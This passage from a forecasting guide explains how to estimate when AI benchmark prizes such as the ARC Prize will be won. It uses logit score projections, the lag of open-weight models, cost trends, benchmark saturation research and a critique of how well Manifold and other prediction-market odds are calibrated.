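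Averaging the contests' individual shares would stop the long contests from dominating, but it creates another bias. The count for each contest stops at the first win, so a contest won in its first round contributes 100%. If the true chance were 20% in every round and each contest continued until somebody won, the average share would be about 40%. Dividing total wins by total rounds is less distorted, provided the forecaster also checks how much the result changes without the longest contests.

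## Projecting scores forward to the winning threshold

A base rate of 17% or 33% doesn't reflect how close anyone is to winning. When an organiser publishes scores, a forecaster can also project them forward to see whether they reach the threshold before entries close. If the contest excludes frontier models, the forecaster can either project the entrants' own scores or project frontier scores and add the time that entrants need to catch up.

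### Why percentage points mislead

A straight line fitted to percentage scores eventually passes 100%, which no system can score. It also counts each percentage point as equal progress, although going from 50% to 51% removes one failure in fifty and going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining failures.

The logit avoids both problems. For a score of s per cent, it is the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%:

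L = ln( s / (100 − s) )

| Score | Score ÷ shortfall | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | −3.48 |
| 24% | 0.32 | −1.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| 91.25% | 10.4 | 2.34 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

To turn a logit L back into a percentage score, the forecaster calculates 100 / (1 + e^−L). A gain of 0.1 logits raises the score by about 2.5 points at 50%, 1.3 points at 85% and 0.3 points at 3%.

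A simple model shows why logits might rise in a straight line. Suppose a system with skill θ solves a puzzle of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). If all the puzzles are equally difficult, the logit of the score is θ − b, so steady growth in skill gives a straight line. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, and the line bends if some are much harder than the rest.

### ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025

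The best entrant had scored 24% when the 2025 contest closed on 3 November, and the next contest would close on 2 November 2026. To reach 85% in those twelve months, entrants had to gain 1.73 + 1.15 ≈ 2.89 logits, or about 0.24 a month.

Frontier models were improving much faster than that. They went from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, a gain of 5.18 logits in nine months, or about 0.58 a month. But about half the gain in logits, and two-thirds of the gain in percentage points, came after November 2025, so nobody making a forecast then could have used it.

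The data available by September 2025 gave an even steeper line. Berman's program had scored 29.4%, 2.60 logits above the 3.0% scored in May, or a rise of 0.65 a month over four months. This estimate is rough because 3% of 120 puzzles is fewer than four. If the true level in May was 2%, the rate was 0.75 a month, and if it was 5%, the rate was 0.52. Berman's program also called a commercial model many times per puzzle, so part of the gain came from comparing it with a single model.

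The table shows when entrants would have reached 85% if they had improved at various rates from 3 November 2025. The second row assumes that nobody beat Berman's score before that date.

| Scores used | Logits per month | Entrants reach 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, May to September 2025 | 0.65 | mid-March 2026 |
| Frontier, May to early November 2025 | 0.43 | late May 2026 |
| Entrants during the 2024 contest (33% to 55.5% in about five months) | 0.19 | mid-February 2027 |
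| Best score, 2020 to early 2024 | 0.016 | late 2040 |

Projecting at frontier rates of improvement gives a win well before the deadline, while projecting at the entrants' own 2024 rate gives a win three months after it. Entrants actually went from 24% to 91.25% between the two closing dates, a gain of 0.29 logits a month, which was half the frontier rate but enough to win.

The logit line was fairly accurate for frontier models. Extended from September at 0.65 logits a month, it reaches 85% in mid-January 2026, about a month before a model scored 84.6%. A straight line in percentage points reaches 85% in late May. This is only one case, and a forecaster in November could not have known that the rate would hold.

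The forecast therefore depended on whether entrants could follow frontier models. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mainly a matter of engineering, while closing the efficiency gap still required new ideas. This was encouraging but not decisive, because entrants had to reach 85% within tight hardware limits, which required both engineering and new ideas.

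### The delay before open-weight models catch up

The second method starts from the date when frontier models reach the threshold. It adds the delay before an open-weight model reaches it, then the time entrants need to get such a model running within the contest's limits.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were three months behind on average, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026 it estimated that the delay had averaged four months since January. The gap was 8 index points, up from about 7 in the earlier estimate.

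The delay varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months for a visual and spatial reasoning test in which models interpret photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or 0.23 logits a month, close to the rate that ARC entrants needed.

The delay between closed and open-weight models can also change when a new method arrives. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first strong open-weight reasoning model appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

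For a prize with a fixed threshold, the time an open model takes to match a closed model's score is a more useful figure than its distance from the current frontier, which can look much worse. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Both scored 51 on an index where the best closed model had already reached 60. That nine-point gap would not have mattered for a prize that required a score of 51.

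These estimates include open-weight models of any size, many of which are too large to run in a contest. An ARC-AGI-2 entrant's four processors have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, but the open-weight Qwen3-235B needs about 118 gigabytes for its 235 billion parameters, even when they are compressed to half a byte each. Entrants can quickly adopt a smaller model once it is good enough. One team that won an interim prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 locally. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and to models that can process images, and found that hand-built tools made its results worse.

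### The falling price of the same score

Contest hardware limits work like a price limit. NVARC's winning entry in 2025 cost about $0.20 per puzzle, so a method that costs $2 per puzzle has to become about ten times cheaper before an entrant can use it. If the price of a given score falls r-fold each year, the number of months it takes to fall by a factor of F is

12 × ln F / ln r

A method that is three times too expensive takes 5.7 months to become affordable if prices fall tenfold a year, and 3.4 months if they fall fiftyfold.

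Prices on ARC-AGI-2 fell faster than either rate. In early December 2025, Poetiq's program, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $31 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Eleven months later, Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67% on the contest's hardware. If their run cost about as much as NVARC's on the same processors, the price of a score at this level fell about 155-fold.

That figure probably overstates the general trend. Poetiq paid commercial prices and was trying for a record, and Gemini 3 Pro without Poetiq's program scored 31% for $0.81 per puzzle. Some of the fall in cost also happened almost immediately. In late December, Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder.

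The cost of solving the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell even further. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% in December 2024 at about $200 per puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a specialised model with 75 million parameters matched that score after a little over four hours on one H100 processor, including training. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about 3 cents for each of the 400 public puzzles, several thousand times cheaper than o3-preview was 21 months earlier. But the two systems were scored on different tests, and Cognizant trained its model only on ARC data. A forecaster should not expect a similar fall on a benchmark for which nobody has built a specialised system.

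### A range of dates

A forecaster in November 2025 could have combined these estimates into a fast case and a slow case. The fast case projects Berman's 29.4% score forward at 0.65 logits a month and uses Epoch AI's three-month delay. The slow case halves the rate and doubles the delay. Both assume that the first good enough open-weight model costs three times too much to run, which is an invented figure.

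| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reaches 85% | mid-January 2026 | mid-May 2026 |
| Open-weight delay | 3 months | 6 months |
| Time for the price to fall threefold | 3.4 months | 5.7 months |
| Eligible entrant reaches 85% | late July 2026 | early May 2027 |

If every date in the range is equally likely, the chance of a win by the deadline of 2 November 2026 is about one in three. Dates near the middle are probably more likely than those at the ends, because reaching either end would take good or bad luck at every step. The middle is in mid-December, six weeks after the deadline, so giving more weight to the dates around it lowers the chance of a win, to about 24% if the weight rises steadily from each end to the middle. A forecaster could reasonably have said anything from 20% to 35%.

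By June 2026 the range was much narrower. A frontier model had come within half a point of 85% in February, and the latest estimate of the open-weight delay was four months. Adding that delay and the same 3.4 to 5.7 months for the price to the February date gives a range of late September to early December. The deadline was near the middle of that range, so the chance of a win was about even.

The open-weight delay and the time it takes prices to fall overlap, because new open-weight models are often cheaper too, so adding both in full makes the projected date somewhat too late. But developers may tune open-weight models to public benchmarks, in which case the published delays would understate the delay on a hidden test.

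### Research on predicting scores

Training a model with more computing power improves it fairly predictably by some measures, but benchmark scores are harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) investigated why, using multiple-choice tests. For several model families, benchmarks and scoring methods, it measured how closely the score on each question tracked the computing power used to train the models in a family.

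Much of the explanation was whether the score considered the correct answer's probability among everything the model could write or only among the listed options. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 10%, and that of one wrong option from 1% to 12%. The correct answer is now five times as likely, but the model picks the wrong one, so its score on that question falls from one to zero. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

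This research covers models whose training compute is known. A forecaster usually has to project scores over time without knowing how much compute will go into the next model, which adds another source of error. The projections for earlier contests were off by between nine weeks, for the Netflix Prize, and four years, for computer chess.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest score seen so far. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied.

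By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four private tests.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. If the best model scores 92.5% on a 120-question test and the fifth-best scores 84.6%, their method gives an index of 0.71, which is high. Using the actual number of questions gives 0.02, which is low. They tested this choice and found that it barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18.3% of benchmarks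 stayed in the same saturation category.

The small difference in saturation between young and old benchmarks is also a poor guide to how long a benchmark lasts. If the youngest group averages one year old and unsaturated benchmarks have the same chance of becoming saturated each year, more than 95% should be saturated by age six. The observed share was far lower, perhaps because the study included only benchmarks with fairly up-to-date leaderboards. Developers tend to stop using saturated tests, so the old tests still in use are likely to be the more durable ones.

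Saturation is also different from passing a prize threshold. A benchmark with five models tied at 40% could count as saturated under this index, while a prize for 85% would remain far off. A benchmark can also seem likely to stay unsaturated shortly before models score highly on it. The study listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder.

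### Faulty questions and thresholds near 100%

Some benchmarks contain questions that no honest system can get right, such as coding problems whose tests reject correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems of some kind in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. If faulty questions limit the score to c per cent, the forecaster can replace 100 with c in the formula for the logit:

L = ln( s / (c − s) )

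The next table shows how such a limit would change the distance from 24% to 85%.

| Highest possible score | Logits from 24% to 85% | Months at 0.3 logits a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.89 | 9.6 |
| 95% | 3.23 | 10.8 |
| 90% | 3.85 | 12.8 |
| 86% | 5.39 | 18.0 |

With a twelve-month window, a system could still win in time if the limit on scores is 95%, but not if it is 90%. A forecaster can learn little about the limit from early scores, because the curves for different limits look almost the same until systems get close to them. The forecaster has to inspect the questions, or check whether people can answer all of them, as ARC Prize did.

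A threshold of 100% has an infinite logit, so a straight-line projection in logits never reaches it. Real systems can still get a perfect score because a test has a finite number of questions. If a system has a 99% chance of solving each of 120 puzzles independently, it has about a 30% chance of solving them all. An even chance of a perfect score requires 99.4% per puzzle, a logit of 5.15. That is 3.4 logits above 85%, a larger gap than the one between 24% and 85%. A forecaster who assumes the last 15 points will be quick to gain will expect the win much too early.

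### Sudden jumps

Scores often rise in steps when a new model comes out. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% about three months later, according to Alberto. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July 2026, and on 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%. Between July and September, the record rose by about 1.4 logits.

Strict marking, such as ARC's rule that every cell must be right, can turn steady improvement in cell accuracy into a jump in score. Suppose a grid has 100 cells and errors are independent. A system that gets 99% of cells right solves 37% of such grids, and one that gets 99.9% right solves 90%. The cell error rate falls by a factor of ten, but the leaderboard shows only the rise from 37% to 90%.

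Changes to the test set-up can also make scores jump. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and summarise older material, compared with the official 7.8%. The same model therefore gained 2.0 logits, equal to more than three months of frontier progress on ARC-AGI-2. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) implies a starting score of about 13%, which would make the gain 1.4 logits. Either way, a forecaster should not draw a trend line through scores from different set-ups.

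When progress comes in steps, counting the expected releases instead of using a monthly rate can help. If two suitable open-weight models are likely to appear before the deadline, and each has an independent 40% chance of being good enough, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If the second arrives too close to the deadline for entrants to adapt it, the chance falls to 40%.

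### Overfitting to the public test

A team that keeps the program with the best leaderboard score is partly selecting for luck, so that program tends to score lower on the private set. ARC Prize gives MindsAI's 2025 entry a score of 15.42% in one place and 12.64% in its table of private scores. The higher figure is probably from the leaderboard. The difference is 0.23 logits, about one month's progress at the rate entrants needed.

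A program written for known problems can fail completely on new ones. With software hand-built for one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A forecaster should give little weight to high scores on public problems unless the same system has also been tested on hidden ones.

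Training for a benchmark can help win a prize if the hidden problems resemble the public ones. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour names even though their instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training and was probably helping its scores, though they could not say by how much. The same training would also help an entrant reach 85%, so a forecaster interested only in the prize should not lower projected scores to correct for it.

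### New versions of a benchmark

When an organiser replaces the puzzles, forecasters can no longer use the old trend line as a starting point. Frontier models scored near 85% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, but none reached 1% on the new games.

Scores from systems tested on both versions give a rough conversion between the two. Besides Cognizant's model, these systems include the Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network whose paper won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, and a small model that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*.

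| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fall in points | Fall in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant, eight models combined | 80% | 22% | 58 | 2.7 |
| Cognizant, one model | 76% | 17% | 59 | 2.7 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | 37 | 2.2 |
| Vakde | 44% | 7% | 37 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 7 | 1.4 |

The four small systems lost between 37 and 59 points on the harder puzzles, but the loss was more consistent in logits, at 2.2 to 2.7. A forecaster could use this logit range to estimate how another small system would do on those puzzles. The range does not fit Opus 5, which lost much less, so a forecaster should calculate it from systems similar to those likely to enter.

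Scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't be converted this way to scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the two benchmarks measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the system took, then squares the result. A system that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. If it cuts that to 1.25 times as many, it scores 64%, a gain of 1.7 logits without solving any more levels. A forecaster can still plot these scores as logits, but the model in which each puzzle is either solved or failed no longer justifies drawing a straight line through them.

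## How far to trust prediction-market odds on a prize

Prediction-market odds are other people's estimates, and they sometimes reflect information about entrants that published scores don't include. On Manifold, people bet play money, called mana (Ṁ), by buying shares that pay Ṁ1 if a question resolves the way they chose, so a yes share that costs Ṁ0.45 implies a 45% chance. Manifold's users bet on at least ten questions about the ARC Prize, and sometimes gave very different odds on the same event.

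### The odds on the ARC Prize

The two main questions were whether someone would claim the Grand Prize before January 2026 and before January 2027. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* should have resolved no, since ARC Prize reported after the 2025 contest that the prize remained unclaimed. The answer to the other question should be yes, given the results of 4 December 2026. The Brier scores in the table assume those outcomes.

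| Date of price | Before January 2026 | Brier score | Before January 2027 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 22% | 0.048 | 45% | 0.30 |
| May 2025 | 2% | 0.0004 | 35% | 0.42 |
| September 2025 | 8% | 0.006 | – | – |
| 24 November 2025 | 9% | 0.008 | – | – |
| 16 December 2025 | – | – | 55% | 0.20 |
| 7 February 2026 | – | – | 46% | 0.29 |
| 17 June 2026 | – | – | 45% | 0.30 |

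The last two prices, 9% and 45%, have an average Brier score of 0.155. Answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25, and using the 33% base rate would have scored 0.28. Traders did better than either rule, but two questions are very little evidence.

The market's 9% price is hard to defend. Entries for the year had closed three weeks earlier and the best private score was 24%, so the correct probability was practically zero. Yet the price was a point higher than in September.

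The 45% in June 2026 was more reasonable, because a projection from frontier scores also gave about even odds then. But the price had hardly moved since 7 February, even though a frontier model had since come within half a point of 85%, which should have raised the estimate, and the deadline had come four months closer, which should have lowered it. Traders may have decided that these cancelled out. But only eight more people had joined the market in that time, so many of the earlier traders may not have come back.

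### One question, two conditions

Traders on Manifold's January 2027 question had to consider both the winning score and which prize was called the ARC Grand Prize. The main rule required a winning submission with at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. If ARC Prize published a new test or changed the threshold, the question would instead depend on the payout of "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize", or a binding public commitment to pay it.

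In 2026 ARC Prize gave the name to an award with no minimum score, so the two conditions no longer described the same prize. The table shows how the question could then have resolved under each of three readings.

| What happens in the contest | Only the score counts | Only the name counts | The Grand Prize winner must also have 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reaches 85%, and the best write-up wins the Grand Prize | no | yes | no |
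| One team reaches 85%, and a lower-scoring team wins the Grand Prize | yes | yes | no |
| A team with 85% wins the Grand Prize | yes | yes | yes |

In the first case, a trader who bet no because they expected scores to stay below 85% would have been right about the score but could still have lost the bet. In the second, a trader who bet yes because they correctly expected an 85% score could have lost if the resolver applied the rules strictly.

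In March 2026 ARC Prize wrote that it would award the grand prize that year to the top score. Under the clause about changes, a literal-minded trader could have called this a public commitment to pay and asked for the question to resolve yes at once, more than eight months before the results. But the commitment was arguably not binding, since first place also depended on an interview and on the type of solution, and ARC Prize kept discretion over all its awards.

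The actual result avoids most of this trouble. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen scored 91.25% and won the main prize, which ARC Prize was awarding for the first time. That meets both the score condition and the name condition. If "main prize" is a loose description and someone else won the write-up award, each condition would still be met separately, though a strict resolver would want to know the other winner's score. A very literal reader could also object that the question refers to a "$1 million Grand Prize", while the award ARC Prize called by that name was $275,000 for a write-up.

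A forecaster can estimate how much the wording matters. Let s be the chance that an eligible team reaches 85%, a the chance that the resolver would accept the name alone, and b the chance that ARC Prize pays the Grand Prize even if nobody reaches 85%. If an 85% score always leads to a yes,

P(yes) = s + (1 − s) × a × b

If s is 12%, a is 50% and b is 95%, the chance of a yes is 54%, so even someone who was very pessimistic about the score should have bought yes shares at 45%.

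One real-money question, for which the market explorer Struct lists 326 traders and $135,000 of volume, had much clearer wording. The question was whether any team would score at least 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 3 November 2025, with ARC Prize's confirmation as the only evidence. The wording did not mention a prize, so a change of name could not affect it. But it set no deadline for the confirmation and did not specify whether a team had to stay within the contest's hardware limits.

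### An automated trader's case for 12%

Around the end of April 2026, an automated trader on Manifold estimated a 12% chance of a win before January 2027, bet against it, and published its reasons. The best contest score was 24%, 61 points short, with eight months left. The trader put the best frontier-model score at about 77%. It also took the launch of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that ARC Prize expected the prize to stay unclaimed.

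A 12% forecast for something that then happens has a Brier score of 0.77, but the score alone doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, since such events should happen about one time in eight. The reasoning is easier to judge, and a forecaster could have found several faults in it at the time:

- A frontier model had scored 84.6% in February, so 77% was already out of date.
- The 24% came from a contest that had closed six months earlier, before several important open-weight models existed.
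- Entrants had until 2 November, so they had about six months left, not eight. This error made the estimate too high, whereas the other three made it too low.
- ARC Prize had already said that it would pay the grand prize that year, so the launch of a new benchmark was poor evidence that it expected not to.

The automated trader staked only Ṁ45. Bets this small move a price very little, so a published argument for or against a win can be worth reading even when the price barely reflects it. On a larger Manifold question, a trader asked to justify an 85% score answered that the reasons were mostly "vibes".

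### How many questions a calibration test needs

Suppose a forecaster states a probability of p₀ for a series of events whose true rate is p₁. The number of independent questions needed to detect the difference is about

n = ( 1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the stated probability is 10% and the true rate is 20%, n is about 86 questions. Telling 45% from 55% takes about 194, because outcomes vary more when the probability is near 50%.

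Manifold's ARC questions fall far short of that number, because a dozen questions about the 2025 and 2026 contests are mostly different bets on the same two outcomes. A win is 3.75 times as likely if the true chance was the market's 45% as it is if the true chance was the automated trader's 12%. After a win, someone who began with no preference between the two estimates should therefore favour the market's by about 79% to 21%. A single win is still far too little evidence to show that prices of 45% are calibrated.

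Page and Clemen (2013) analyzed thousands of trades in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before a question ended, but that when the end was far away, traders priced unlikely events too high and likely ones too low. This bias is relevant to benchmark prizes because forecasters often look up the odds a year before the deadline.

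*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) reports the same pattern in more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet dollars. Prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss on 5-cent contracts means the events happened about 2% of the time.

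That discount may not carry over to a prize market on Manifold, because most Kalshi questions have little in common with an AI contest and Kalshi traders risk real money. The direction of the bias is still useful, because its likely causes apply to both sites.

### Why traders leave a wrong price alone

Correcting a price means tying up money until the question resolves. Suppose an event has a true probability of q, the question resolves in T years, and traders could earn a return of r per year elsewhere. A no share is then worth (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T today, and a yes share is worth q/(1 + r)^T. Nobody has a reason to trade while the price lies between

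q / (1 + r)^T and 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

If an event has a 5% chance and traders can earn 10% a year elsewhere, neither side of the bet has a better expected return while the market odds are between 4.5% and 13.6% with a year to run, or between 4.1% and 21.5% with two years. Both ranges extend much further above 5% than below it, so an unlikely event can stay overpriced. A site can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money in open bets.

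Locked-up money explains very little of the 9% price on 24 November 2025. With 38 days left and the same 10% annual return, it could keep the price of an impossible event at about 1%. A trader who knew the event was impossible would pass up the profit at 9% only if other bets returned nearly 150% a year.

Thin trading is a better explanation. People on Manifold trade mostly with an automatic market maker, a formula that sells shares from a pool and changes the price with every purchase. In a simple version, the pool holds Y yes shares and N no shares, the price of yes is N/(Y + N), and each trade leaves Y × N unchanged. If the pool starts with 1,000 of each, a bet of Ṁ225 on yes raises the price from 50% to 60%.

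Pushing a low price lower costs far more. In the same pool, a trader would have to stake about Ṁ6,770 on no to bring the price from 9% down to 1%, and would earn about Ṁ214 when the question resolved. The return is only 3% because each share costs more than the one before. A trader with a few hundred mana would get the best returns available and leave the price at about 8%. Manifold showed 78 traders and Ṁ47,000 of total bets in both September and November, so hardly anyone had tried to lower the price in between.

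Price differences between questions about the same event are the clearest sign of thin trading. In February 2025 Manifold had one question about a win before January 2027 at 45% and another about a win by the end of 2026 at 63%. A trader could have bought yes on the first and no on the second for Ṁ82 and collected Ṁ100 if both resolved the same way. But the money would have been locked up for nearly two years, for a return of about 11% a year, and the trader could have lost the whole stake if a difference in wording made the first resolve no and the second yes. By May the prices were 35% and 37%.

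Questions with several possible answers had even fewer traders. By 6 December 2025, only two people had traded on Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* Six of its eight two-year periods, from 2029–2030 to 2039–2040, stood at exactly 10% each, which suggests that nobody had thought about them individually. The first period, 2025–2026, stood at 21%, while the yes-or-no question stood at 55% ten days later. By February 2026, after four more people had traded, the first period was at 40%, fairly close to the 46% on the yes-or-no question.

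The odds on Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* also conflicted with those on another question. In May 2025 its prices implied a more than 99% chance that someone would win before 2030, while a separate yes-or-no question gave 81%. The multi-year market's total volume was only Ṁ1,665, and a later copy of the page shows the same volume and prices, so nobody had traded in between.

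The 81% was not very informative either. It was the same in February and May 2025, although ARC Prize switched to much harder puzzles between those dates. In the comments on Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before 2030?*, one user admitted to making bad trades in markets with little money to confuse players of a guessing game.

Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) argues from theory and experience that more bettors make a market more accurate. The large public exchanges now handle billions of dollars a month, but little of that is bet on benchmark prizes. More traders also add little accuracy when none of them knows a fact that matters to the outcome. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* had 202 traders and Ṁ370,000 of bets in December 2024, when it stood at 49%. The following March, ARC Prize moved the contest to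 new puzzles. The question's creator had promised to keep the 85% threshold whatever ARC Prize did, and the title later specified the original puzzles. Traders were therefore betting on a prize that entrants could no longer win. By May the price was 5%.

### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts from the site Hypermind. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the forecasts with the results. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. Progress was also faster than they expected on a broad test of knowledge, but somewhat slower on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

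The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, about several benchmarks. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Closed systems reached that standard in July 2025. On three other benchmarks, the experts gave the actual results a 21% to 44% chance, and the superforecasters gave them 7% to 20%.

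Small crowds made similar errors on the original ARC puzzles. The forecasting site Metaculus asks users for probabilities instead of bets. Its question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois* (2024) opened in July 2024. The median answer was July 2026, and forecasters gave only a one-in-four chance of a date before late June 2025. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented its o3 results. Only four forecasters took part, so the question is weak evidence about Metaculus as a whole.

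Wording can also affect when similar questions resolve. Metaculus's *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* was nearly the same as another question, but it was still open in January 2025, with a median forecast of July 2025. A forecaster who expected a system like o3 would have been right on the other question but still waiting for this one to resolve.

Forecasts of what contest entrants would achieve went wrong in the opposite direction.

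| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | happened |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | happened |
| Metaculus, 2024 | date of 85% on the original ARC puzzles | July 2026 | December 2024 |
| Manifold, December 2024 | ARC grand prize by the end of 2025 | 49% chance | did not happen |
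| Manifold, 2025 | top ARC-AGI-2 contest score in 2025 | 41.5% | 24% |

The last row comes from Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, where traders gave the correct score range, 20% to 30%, only a 23% chance. Its prices also implied about a 25% chance of a score of 50% or more, while a separate Manifold question on apparently the same event stood at 16%. Traders at one point gave the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize's $5 million award a 52% chance of being won before 2026, but nobody won it in time either.

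The forecasts that underestimated progress were about what any AI system could do, while those that overestimated it were about entrants working under a contest's rules and deadline. A forecaster should therefore correct for underestimated progress in the reach factor, not in the final probability. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for reach, 0.3 for eligibility and 0.95 for award multiply to 17%. Raising reach to 0.9 brings the total only to 26%, so a prize can remain unlikely to be won even when experts have badly underestimated AI.

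This also explains why deadline questions tend to resolve no even when benchmark progress is fast. Entrants won only about a third of the earlier threshold prizes by their original deadlines, and one in six of the software prizes with short windows. Those counts already include cases where a capable system existed but no eligible entrant had it. They don't adjust for progress being faster now than during most of those contests, which is a reason to treat them as a starting point.

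Forecasters who could watch a live leaderboard did well over short periods. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) collected 50 forecasts of the winning ARC score from 17 people, who did not bet. When the question closed on 4 November, they put 54% on the correct range and 1% on a score of 85% or more. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 forecasters gave a median of about 24% for the best public score at the end of August, with half their probability between 22% and 26.7%. The public score differs from the final private one, but this median was much closer to the eventual 24% than Manifold's 41.5% was.

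Forecasters on Good Judgment Open put the probability at 1%, compared with 8% on Manifold in September and 9% in late November. They did not have to lock up money and could enter any probability, so 17 unpaid people could give a better estimate than a market with 78 traders.

### Adjusting a quoted price

A forecaster who wants to use a market's odds on a prize can apply a few corrections, in this order.

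1. Convert the price to the event of interest. If traders at 45% saw a 20% chance that the resolver would accept the name alone, and a 95% chance that ARC Prize would pay regardless of the score, their implied chance of an 85% score was (0.45 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 32%. If they had not read the new rules, it was 45%. The comments may show which is more likely.

2. Find out when people last traded, and how much. If neither the volume nor the number of traders has changed since important news came out, the forecaster should treat the price as an estimate from before the news. When two questions on the same event disagree, the busier one deserves more weight, provided the wording is equally good.

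3. Check whether a win is still possible. Once entries have closed and the organiser has published private scores below the threshold, the chance is close to zero whatever the price. If entries have closed but the scores are still secret, as in the Vesuvius Challenge, the price may be well informed.

4. Reduce low prices. For a thinly traded question with a year to run, halving a price below 10% is a reasonable default, and the Kalshi results would support a larger cut. Prices between about 20% and 80% need little correction for this bias. Very high prices need a small increase, unless the wording gives the resolver an easy way to say no.

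5. Average the corrected price with an independent estimate, using logits. In December 2025, the price for a win before January 2027 was 55%, and a projection from scores gave about 28%. Their logits are 0.20 and −0.94, and the average converts back to 41%. If the forecaster gives the price half as much weight as the projection because only 70 people had traded, the result is 36%.

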